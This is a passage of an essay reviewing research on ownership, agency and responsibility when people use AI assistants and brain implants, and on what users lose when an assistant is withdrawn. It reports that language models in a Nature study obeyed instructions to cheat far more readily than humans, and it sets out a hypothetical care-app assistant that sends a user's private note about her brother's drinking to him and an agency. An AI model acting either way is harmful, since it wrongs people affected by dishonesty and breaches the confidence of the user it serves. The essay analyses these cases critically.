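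People did not need to be able to do the work alone to feel that it was theirs. Only 42 per cent said they could definitely have done the task they felt was their own without AI, compared with 63 per cent for the task they disowned. Two people had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw, and felt that the AI's pictures had realised their own vision. The disowned tasks were more often routine emails and formatting, which people may never have wanted to call their own, so some of the difference probably comes from the tasks themselves. The survey was also informal, and only 52 people completed it, mostly heavy AI users the researchers reached through their own networks and social media.

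Studies that give everyone the same task avoid the first problem. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT credited themselves with 45 per cent ownership of their code, compared with 81 per cent for students who worked without AI. Of the ChatGPT users, 7 per cent called themselves the full primary author and 38 per cent gave that role to ChatGPT.

Being in charge of the decisions may not be enough to preserve a sense of ownership either. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) compared several ways of building AI into professionals' preparation of a case. People with AI support felt about as free to decide as people without it, but every form of support lowered their sense of ownership. The order in which the person and the AI work may matter more than how they divide the work. One participant in *PeerPen* (2026), a test of a writing aid for people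 who give mental health support online, felt most secure about ownership when writing first and letting the AI strengthen the result. Another, who had mostly edited the AI's text, thought it would have been better to write first.

How well people understand their work can also affect how responsible they feel for it. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents, who could not follow much of the code that AI had produced, said, "I don't even feel responsible for it." The feeling may be sincere, but anyone who later depends on the code will reasonably expect the person who supplied it to answer for its faults.

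### Signing what the AI wrote

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people each produce four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, picked a third from three AI versions, and received the fourth ready-made. They then uploaded all four to a website with a blank field for the author's name.

People felt much less ownership of the three AI postcards than of the one they had written themselves. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned AI as an author. Editing gave people a greater sense of control than receiving a finished text, but it did not make the postcard feel significantly more theirs. Training the model on their own writing made the postcards match their style more closely, also without significantly increasing their sense of ownership.

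Draxler and colleagues repeated the test with 96 people and told them that either an AI or a human ghostwriter had written the text. The mismatch between whose text people felt it was and whose name they put on it was larger for the human ghostwriter, so people do not leave out the AI simply because it is a machine. Little was at stake, though, because the text was a postcard on a test website. People might be more or less careful with a job application.

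### Giving an instruction and feeling that one has acted

With an agent, the user gives an instruction and the software carries it out. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) tested how this feels with a simple game. A player pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. Sometimes players chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

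The researchers measured the feeling of agency indirectly. When people cause something deliberately, they tend to perceive the action and its result as closer together in time than they were. The 47 players in the analysis showed this effect between their key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction themselves made no difference. But when asked directly who had caused the movement, players mostly said they had if they used an arrow key, and mostly said they had not if they used the space bar.

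The players' considered judgment therefore matched their actual control more closely than their immediate feeling did. One weakness of the timing test is that it measured the gap between the computer's voice and the movement, not between the player's key press and the movement. Still, Didion and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions should get them to stop and think about it.

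Other results on the sense of agency are mixed. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) describes a small experiment in which people replied to emails without AI, by prompting an AI, or by answering questions from an AI. They felt less agency and control when answering questions than with either of the other methods, perhaps because the AI's questions determined what the replies would cover. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025) studied whether writing with AI changes how much people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Among 462 participants, this belief grew stronger in people with jobs, while unemployed people tended to feel less in control.

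### Acts under the influence of an implant

People who operate machines with their brain signals have had to work out which results are theirs. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people with severe physical impairments who had tried brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain signals into commands for things such as a painting program or a robotic arm. Two had implanted electrodes and the others wore external sensors.

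When the device did what users intended, they had no doubt that they had done it. Errors were harder to attribute. Walter, whose commands worked about 95 per cent of the time, got cross with himself for not concentrating when one failed. Wolfgang also blamed himself at first, then wondered whether the computer had measured his signals badly. Nicole recalled that more often than not the technicians had to look for a fault in the equipment or the training, because her brain was doing what it should. Users also changed their phrasing, saying "I did" for successes and "there was a wrong command" for failures.

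Outsiders are less hesitant to hold BCI users responsible for what they do through their devices. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial in the journal *NanoEthics*, reports strong support for this in a German survey. It adds that users apparently tend to deny responsibility for failures, but the interviews are more mixed, since some users blamed themselves for errors the machine may have made.

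The question of whether the user was responsible combines four separate questions. Did the user's action cause the result? Could the user have controlled it? Could the user have foreseen it? Had the user accepted the risk by choosing to rely on the device, knowing something like this might happen?

Brown, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics*, discuss a fictional financial adviser, Janet Parsons, who has Parkinson's disease and adjusts her DBS system by thought. More stimulation steadies her hands but impairs her speech. A clinician accidentally lowers the maximum setting without her knowledge, and she begins to shake while pouring coffee and burns her husband's hand. She caused the burn, but she could not control the tremor or foresee that the implant would fail to respond. Brown and colleagues conclude that she did nothing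 wrong.

Later, she is driving her noisy grandchildren and turns the stimulation down so that she can scold them. She sees debris in the road, but the stimulation takes several seconds to build up again, so she cannot steer properly, and the crash breaks another driver's leg. In the final seconds she had no more control over the car than she had over the coffee. But she had controlled the setting a moment earlier and could have foreseen that she might need her hands.

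Brown and colleagues also consider how Parsons's position would differ with other kinds of stimulator. With a conventional one that was always on, she could count on steady hands and could reasonably drive. If she had a closed-loop device that stimulated automatically, at times she could not predict, she might have a duty to behave as if she had no implant. So a user with less control over a device may have to be more cautious about relying on it. The same reasoning would apply to someone deciding how much to let an unpredictable assistant do alone.

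This reasoning assumes that the device leaves the user's judgment intact. In another episode, Parsons keeps the stimulation high at work, becomes boastful and starts making risky trades with clients' money. She could turn it down, but the stimulation keeps her from seeing any reason to. Her friends and colleagues notice the change before she does. It would be unfair to judge her as if she had her usual foresight, and some of the responsibility for acting may pass to the people who can see what is happening. Brown and colleagues think it would still be unreasonable to make every such user switch the device off before a major decision, because severe psychological effects seem to be rare.

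Philosophers disagree about why brain stimulation should excuse a patient's actions. According to Brown and colleagues, Glannon and Klaming hold that the key to a person's identity is psychological continuity, the experience of remaining the same person over time. If stimulation breaks that continuity, blaming the patient afterwards can look like blaming someone else. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility* (2016), Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman argue that responsibility depends partly on how a person came to be as they are, so some changes to the brain can diminish responsibility. *Brain interventions, moral responsibility and control over one's mental life*, a reply to them, adds that it matters whether the intervention bypassed the person's control over their own mind.

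The Dutch patient who chose to live on a psychiatric ward shows why the history matters. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* quotes an account according to which he was not legally accountable while manic. He ran up his debts before he chose the ward, so it is hard to say he had accepted that risk. When he chose the ward, he did accept the risks of mania, much as someone accepts the risks of getting drunk, but he also chose a place where he could do little harm to others.

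### When software finishes the sentence

Language models are starting to make BCIs harder to distinguish from assistants. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) describes systems in which an implant or headset detects something simple, such as "refuse", and a language model turns it into a full sentence in the user's own style. The detection step discards most of what the person had in mind, and the model replaces it with what people in general, or this person in the past, would probably have said.

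If a device or assistant words a user's refusal cruelly, the user controlled the decision to refuse but not the cruel wording. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* adds that children's frontal lobes are still developing, and that an observer may be unable to tell whether a child intended a harmful act or a software error caused it. Someone who types an instruction to an assistant at least leaves a record of what they asked for.

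### Less credit, but just as much blame

In 2023 the bioethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that people can deserve blame for AI-generated work more easily than credit. People usually earn credit through effort or skill, so someone who gets a good essay from a short prompt deserves little. But a person can deserve blame merely for being careless. If the essay contains a libel and the user publishes it without reading it, they may deserve as much blame as if they had written it.

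Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents hesitated to mention AI because they feared others might assume they had done no work at all. One, who had used AI to clarify their thinking, was proud of the result but still wary of the stigma. Such people lose credit they have earned, whereas Porsdam Mann and colleagues are concerned with credit that users never earned. Someone who conceived an illustrated book and rejected picture after picture has a fair claim to credit for the book, even if not for the drawing.

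The users whom Kögel and colleagues interviewed sometimes did the opposite, taking credit for successes and attributing failures to something other than themselves. Both patterns make sense, because users know what they intended and everyone else sees only the result.

The case for blaming the user fully is strong when the assistant's work is easy to check. A user who could have read a three-line email before sending it has little excuse. The case weakens as assistants do more than anyone could realistically review, such as a night's worth of messages and bookings. The user may then be to blame for handing over too much, but that is a different fault from writing each bad message, and often a smaller one.

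### Letting a machine do the cheating

Vague instructions can also make it easier to ask for dishonesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people tasks in which cheating paid and let them instruct a machine to act for them. People asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal or choose examples for the machine to learn from, instead of spelling the cheating out. This held whether delegating was optional or required.

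Suppose a seller can tell an agent either "lie about the mileage" or "get the best price you can". The second instruction lets the seller profit from a lie without having asked for one. But if the seller expects the agent to lie and accepts that, the vaguer wording does not reduce their responsibility. Didion and colleagues' players had a better excuse, because they could not know which way the ghost would go when they pressed the space bar.

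Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for language models or other people to carry out. The machines were far more likely than the humans to obey instructions to cheat fully, although the instructions given to machines were not always more dishonest. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A human assistant who refuses to falsify a form protects the victim, and sometimes the employer too. A provider that sells an agent without this reluctance has removed a safeguard and shares responsibility for what follows, even when the user gave the order.

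### Air Canada's chatbot and agents that buy things

The best-known legal decision on a chatbot's mistake is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a small refund. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this.

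As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, as Law360 reports in *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", as quoted by Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal also held that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another, as Business Law Today explains.

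Under the four tests, this was an easy case. Air Canada put the chatbot on its site, could correct it, could foresee that it might get a fare rule wrong, and benefited from using it. Moffatt had no control over any of this. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, not a court, and it concerned a company's own chatbot. It does not settle who pays when a customer's agent makes the mistake.

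Older rules cover part of that question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. So someone whose agent buys the wrong flight may well be bound by the contract with the airline, and would then have to seek the money from the agent's provider. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, counts software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. Neither law would much help someone whose agent had written a damaging email.

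### A message sent under a standing permission

Ines, whose assistant once drafted a refusal to her brother, now uses an app for families who share the care of a parent. The company that built the app and put it into use is the deployer. It rents the underlying language model from another company, the provider. Ines has given the assistant standing permission to reply to anything about her father's care, so that nobody has to wait.

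One night her brother writes that he could take their father next week, and copies the home-care agency. Ines is asleep. The assistant searches the app and finds a private note she made after a bad day, saying her brother drinks too much to be trusted with their father's tablets. It replies to everyone that Ines does not think the plan is safe, citing his drinking. By morning the agency has opened a formal inquiry and her brother has stopped answering her calls.

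The message accurately reports something Ines once thought, but she had never decided to say it. Armando had the same problem when his device spoke words he had considered and rejected. Ines caused the message the way the players moved the ghost with the space bar, by starting a process without choosing its outcome.

| Test | Ines, the user | App company, the deployer | Model company, the provider |
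|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Wrote the note and gave the permission | Connected private notes to outgoing replies | Supplied the model that composed the message |
| Controlling | Could have narrowed or withdrawn the permission | Chose what the assistant could read and whom it could answer | Shaped how the model treats private information in general |
| Foreseeing | Could expect a clumsy reply, but probably not this one | Could expect private notes to leak into replies | Could expect such leaks somewhere, but not in this family |
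| Accepting the risk | Accepted some awkwardness in return for convenience | Chose to sell replies that nobody reviews | Chose to supply a model for services of this kind |

On these facts the app company seems most to blame, because it made the choice that turned a convenient feature into a dangerous one and was in the best position to foresee the problem. The provider has a smaller share of the blame, which would grow if it had known that its model tended to repeat things told in confidence and had not warned the companies that use it. Ines may have done nothing worse than give broad permission to software she did not fully understand.

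Small changes to the story would shift more of the blame to her. If the assistant had sent a cousin quotes from her notes the week before and she had let it carry on, she could have foreseen what happened. If she had told it to be "brutally honest" with her brother, she would have accepted much more of the risk. If the app had required her approval for any message naming a third person and she had turned that requirement off, the company could fairly point to her choice.

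Suppose instead that Ines had told the assistant never to mention her brother's drinking. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code of 12 open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. It found that whether a limit held depended on how it was implemented, either enforced by code or only given to the model as a written instruction, and that users could not tell which from the conversation. If the app had accepted Ines's rule but only added it as another sentence in the model's instructions, she would have had less control than she thought. The company would be responsible for that too.

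The terms of service might say that Ines accepts all consequences of automatic replies. That could affect whether she can claim anything from the company, but it cannot change what anyone owes her brother, who never agreed to the terms. Even if she is hardly to blame, Ines owes him an explanation and owes the agency a truthful account of what her note meant, and only she can give them.

### Is nobody responsible?

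Someone at the app company might answer that nobody is responsible. Ines did not write the message, the engineers did not know she existed, and the model produced a sentence that no one had chosen. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a responsibility gap. He argued that machines that learn can act in ways their makers cannot predict, so blaming the makers would be unfair and blaming the machine would make no sense.

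The argument requires too much foresight. People can be negligent without predicting exactly what will happen. Parsons did not know there would be debris on the road, and nobody could have predicted this message to this brother. The app company needed only to foresee that an assistant with access to private notes might repeat them.

When several parties share a decision, each is still responsible for its part, just as three people who steal a piano together are each responsible for the theft even if none could have carried it alone. People can also owe compensation without deserving blame. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports that some ethicists compare a BCI user's responsibility to a parent's for a child or an owner's for a dog. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they neither wanted nor could have prevented, because they chose to keep the dog. A company that earns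 money from unattended agents could bear their costs for the same reason, and unlike Ines, it can spread those costs over all its customers.

Treating the assistant as an agent in its own right, as Tesink and colleagues do with their imaginary implant, would not close the responsibility gap, since an assistant has no money to pay compensation and may not be open to blame. People's sense of who made a choice can be misleading. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built their own AI companions. They knew they had set the timer that activated the companion, but they felt that what it did next was its own choice, even though they had decided to leave that choice to it.

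Part of the argument still holds. If Ines had written the message herself, her brother could have been angry with her for meaning to hurt him, and she could have apologised for that. Here, several people may have been careless without any of them meaning to hurt him. He can get a correction, an apology for the carelessness and perhaps some money, but nobody can honestly apologise to him for having said it.

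## What happens to users when the assistant is taken away?

Suppose Ines deletes the family-care app after it reveals her brother's drinking to everyone. She now has to write every reply herself, which takes time she used to spend on other things. She may find she has become worse at wording difficult messages, and she may miss having something to consult at midnight. She may also start phoning her cousin for advice, as she did before she had the app. These are four different effects, and she could experience one without the others, though people might call any of them dependence.

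| Effect of removal | In Ines's case | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the help | Replies take longer again | The same person works faster or better with the assistant than without it |
| Losing a skill | Her own replies are worse than before she had the app | Unaided work gets worse after a period of use, compared with similar people who had no assistant |
| Distress | She misses the assistant or feels lost without it | Mood falls after the removal, on a tested scale, by more than it does in people who kept theirs |
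| Changed habits | She asks her cousin instead | Records of whom people ask and how they spend their time, before and after |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use "atrophy" to mean only the loss of a skill. Rita Leggett grieved for her implant but did not lose a skill, since she later managed some of its work herself.

Questionnaires often mix these effects. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that some defined dependence one way and measured it another. One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a statement about preferring ChatGPT for finding information. Someone who simply likes it better than a search engine would score higher. Another study used seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. *A scoping review on the mental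 health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76 per cent of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence, but it is hard to tell from that figure what would happen to them if they lost the chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. All of them already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether anyone had sent ChatGPT a message from another device.

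The people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, but the effect was small (β = −0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation). If both groups had started out equally lonely, the average abstainer would have ended up less lonely than about 54 per cent of the one-day group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Abstainers also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. In daily surveys they reported dealing with more people than the one-day group did, and this gap widened over the two weeks.

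When describing how their social lives had changed, only about 8 per cent of abstainers said they had gone to other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Others said they had sought out more conversation, or had more free time because they spent less time on a device. About 42 per cent described an improvement, another 42 per cent noticed little or no change, and 9 per cent reported worse or mixed experiences.

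This is evidence against the expectation that removal mainly harms people. Abstainers' mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly, and they worked about as many hours as the one-day group. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much people got done, so abstainers could have lost a good deal of help without it showing up in the results.

The difference in loneliness was, if anything, larger two weeks after people had resumed using AI (β = −0.16). By then the abstainers also reported feeling more competent and freer to act as they chose (β = 0.18 for each), although neither difference had been significant at the end of the fortnight without AI. Going without AI may have shown people that they could manage, though perhaps they took time to realise it. The late differences may also be partly due to chance, since the result for feeling free to act was borderline and only about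 70 per cent of the original participants answered the follow-up survey.

It is unclear whether the abstainers kept their new habits. They reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The abstainers may have cut down on other assistants, or they may have misjudged their own use, as most participants did in Cheng and colleagues' study of oracle requests.

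Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. This fits the idea that people become more tightly coupled to a tool as they arrange their routines around it, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways.

Uneven dropout may have biased the main result. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the abstainers, who stood to earn an $80 bonus. If the one-day participants who left had the busiest social lives, the abstainers would look less lonely by comparison with those who remained. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates, but such adjustments can account only for what the researchers know about the people who left. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how lonely they said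 they were.

The other limitation is that everyone who took part had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt they could not do without it probably never joined. Participants also knew they would get it back. Leggett had neither that choice nor that assurance when she lost her implant.

An experiment that added AI conversations instead of removing an assistant gives some support to the finding on loneliness. Fortune (2026) reports on a study by the research network CESifo of 12,365 French adults, in which conversations with a chatbot over 28 days left people lonelier, even though they thought the conversations had gone well. Loneliness therefore appears to rise when AI conversations are added and fall when AI assistants are removed, at least over a few weeks.

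### Working unaided after the help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on what people can do without AI after using it, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. In one, people worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and people had three more problems to solve alone. A comparison group did all 15 without help. Anyone could skip a problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

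| Task | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI help | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only six of the 191 with AI, presumably because people with AI who were bad at fractions could pass by copying its answers. The AI group therefore kept most of its weakest members, while the comparison group lost them. In the next experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI and used those results to decide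 whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

How well people did without the assistant seemed to depend on how they had used it. In that second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the few who ignored it solved 89 per cent, well above the comparison group. Ignoring it can't have taught them more about fractions than not having it, so the groups probably differed in motivation or ability to begin with, even though their scores on the earlier test were similar.

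It is also doubtful that anyone lost the skill itself, because adults do not forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The comparison group had had more practice by the time of the final problems. Some of the AI group may also have stopped trying, since their pay did not depend on their answers and doing a sum by hand is tedious when a machine was doing it a minute earlier. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder. They add that people who seldom work without help don't find out what they are capable of. If both suggestions are right, each use of the assistant makes the next one more tempting, but the experiments were too short to show whether this happens.

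Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts until the next day. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework still did worse later. In another trial they cite, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it afterwards, though a version that guided them instead of simply answering prevented some of the harm. The students in these trials too were still learning, so they may have failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one they already had.

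People who were already skilled provide a better test of loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several centres who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel in which AI can point out suspicious growths. After the doctors had become used to AI, they did worse in examinations without it. This result comes closest to showing atrophy, and such a decline could harm patients. But the study was observational. It compared different periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so changes in workload or in the patients might explain some of the decline.

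Evidence from surveys is weaker still. Most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed questioned people only once, and more than half recruited students. In one study, dependent users doubted their abilities when they could not use AI, but people can feel incapable without an assistant and still do the work well. Two other studies looked at actual skills, and their results conflicted.

### When a familiar system changes or disappears

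Distress has had the most publicity of these effects, largely because of what happened to users of Replika and GPT-4o. In 2023, the maker of Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role play from it. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a study of the reaction on a Reddit forum, where users expressed grief, anger and a sense of loss. It compares these responses to withdrawal from an addiction. The comparison is loose, since people may well be angry when a company takes away part of something they value and have paid for.

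OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), ChatGPT's default model switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In early 2026 it announced that it would retire the model that February. Many users called the newer models "cold" or "soulless". The paper tested that claim on successive GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. Users may have mistaken an unfamiliar manner for coldness, or they may have valued something about GPT-4o that the test did not measure.

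Users protested for practical reasons as well as out of affection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of #keep4o posts, found that people had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. One wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". This user had mainly lost a source of help, while others wrote as if a colleague had gone. Many objected that nobody had asked them: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

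*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts from the same movement by theme. Thirty per cent were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another 11 per cent were about the campaign itself, and 10 per cent were about users' rights and AI governance. These are shares of posts, so a few very active people could have written many of them. Because the posts come from a campaign to keep the model, they can't show how common distress was among GPT-4o users overall.

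*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or gone, or who feared this might happen. Replika was the companion studied most often. After an update, a new content filter or a shutdown, users described crying, insomnia, anxiety and a feeling that the companion had become someone else. Some wrote of murder or death. Some also felt unable to grieve openly because friends and relatives often did not take the loss seriously.

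Some users rewrote their prompts or worked around the new restrictions to recover the old personality. Others copied their conversation histories to another service and tried to rebuild the companion there, and some uninstalled the app. In three of the studies, the disruption led some users to spend more time on relationships with other people, much as some of Zhao and colleagues' abstainers did.

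The distress in these accounts seems real, but its frequency and severity are unknown. Seven of the 14 studies were purely qualitative, and none could show that the change caused the symptoms. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues point out that the reports of anxiety, addiction and withdrawal came largely from users' online posts, without clinical assessment. People who were mildly annoyed, or who moved to another app and forgot about it, are unlikely to have posted. The review also left out studies of general-purpose assistants used for practical tasks, so its findings apply better to someone who has lost an AI partner than to someone like Marek.

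### Attachment, addiction or an ordinary loss

Psychologists disagree about whether grief for a chatbot is evidence of attachment. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, misses when absent, turns to for comfort, and relies on as a secure base from which to explore the world. The researcher Julian De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four signs, according to an account published by Harvard. He draws partly on a study of 14 Replika users who had made the app part of their routines. Another study, described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), found that some users grieved when their companions' personalities changed.

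*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that reached the opposite conclusion. According to the review, people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review instead describes a wide range of involvement.

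The review's caution seems justified. To show attachment, researchers would need to find its signs together in the same people and show that the signs depend on one particular companion. Missing a chatbot is not enough, because people also miss a favourite café. The strongest evidence would be that the companion serves as a secure base, meaning that having it helps someone do things away from it. The attachment would then be partly good, which is easy to forget when attachment is mentioned alongside addiction.

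Addiction requires something else, such as being unable to stop or continuing despite serious harm. In the deactivation experiment, 81 per cent of the regular users who were assigned to abstain and completed the study went the full two weeks without AI. Regular use therefore does not by itself make people unable to stop, although anyone too addicted to volunteer would not have taken part.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a journal editorial, suggests distinguishing the loss of an assistant's abilities from the loss of a particular companion. A person who depends on the abilities should be satisfied with an equally capable assistant, but someone attached to a particular companion may not be. The editorial proposes that difficulty adapting to the loss of one particular AI relationship could predict lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. It presents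 this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. The #keep4o business user and the user who wanted to choose whom to talk to might respond quite differently to the offer of an equivalent model.

Users' distress can also matter even if it isn't a disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that being upset when a support service suddenly stops may be an expected response, and partly a consumer protection issue. On that view, what providers owe their users does not depend on whether psychologists call the bond an attachment.

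### Which skills a person can afford to lose

A person can lose a skill without losing agency if she still chooses her goals and can notice mistakes. Sailors used to work out their position by measuring the height of the sun or a star above the horizon, and most now use satellite navigation. A sailor who can't navigate by the stars is in trouble if her receiver fails, so she has good reason to carry a spare. But she still chooses the harbour, and she can check the receiver's reading against a lighthouse or the depth of the water.

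Judging one's own relationships is different. Suppose Ines spends two years asking an assistant what her brother's messages mean and whether she is being unfair to him, and gradually gets worse at judging these things herself. She uses that ability to decide what she wants from him as well as how to get it. It is also her main protection against bad advice, because most of the assistant's information about her brother comes from her. A second assistant would be a poor backup because it would rely on the same account.

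On most accounts of what makes a choice one's own, the loss would affect whether her choices are hers. She can endorse her wish to keep her distance from him only if she can reflect on it, and she can explain it to him only if she understands her reasons. A sailor who loses a sextant, by contrast, can still endorse and explain a voyage.

People have always asked friends for help in judging their relationships, and some judge badly without it. A woman whose partner has convinced her that every quarrel is her fault may see the situation more accurately with an assistant than she did by herself. It is therefore fair to question whether people should always reach their own verdicts. But she needs to keep the ability to weigh a verdict, which includes recognizing when the adviser has misunderstood. Asking for help can strengthen that ability or replace it, depending on what she does with the answer.

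Many skills fall between these cases. Liu and colleagues note that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even though fractions seem safe to leave to a calculator. An adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions has lost much less than a child who never learned. Agency is also not the only reason to preserve a skill. A doctor who becomes worse at spotting growths during colonoscopies may lose none of her own agency, but her patients are harmed.

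None of these experiments tested whether asking an assistant about relationships makes people worse at judging them. The results on fractions can't answer this question, because people get practice with relationships throughout the day without seeking it out. Researchers could find out by asking people to predict how a friend or partner will answer a set of questions, then repeating the test without AI after some of them have spent several months asking an assistant about their quarrels.

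## Which designs keep the user in charge of the decision?

In treatment with a brain stimulator, patients usually set the goals by saying what they want to be able to do, and clinicians choose the voltages. Designers of AI assistants also have to decide which choices belong to the user, and implant clinics have already tried several answers.

### Who controls a stimulator

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked 52 people with Parkinson's disease how much they wanted to control their own stimulation settings, before surgery and again three and six months after it. The researchers expected the wish for control to grow, but it shrank, while patients' sense of control over their lives rose. Before surgery, 49 per cent of the 39 patients with complete interviews gave reasons for wanting to be in charge of the settings.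 One said, "I don't want someone else having a remote telling me what to do." After six months only 31 per cent gave such reasons, and 77 per cent, including some of the same patients, gave reasons for wanting no control beyond the on-off switch.

These patients could only switch the device on or off, and they may have lost interest in further control because nobody had offered it to them. But several who had thought before surgery that the switch gave them no control later felt that it put them in charge. Klein and colleagues interviewed people with psychiatric DBS, and most of them also preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team.

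One compromise is to give patients a controller that works only within limits set by a doctor. Spinal cord stimulators have long had such controllers, according to *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations*, a manufacturer's account. But the limits can be wrong. In *Remote Programming in Patients With Parkinson's Disease After Deep Brain Stimulation*, five of 27 patients had poorly controlled symptoms because they could not raise the voltage far enough themselves. A clinician changed the limit remotely in 15 minutes. Limits therefore work best when the patient can quickly reach someone with the authority to widen them.

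### When more control makes things worse

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* retells the case of a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. His neurologist tried settings from one to five volts. At four volts the man rated his happiness ten out of ten and felt no anxiety, but at five the ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety shot up. They agreed on three volts. The next day he asked to go home a "little happier", and the neurologist refused.

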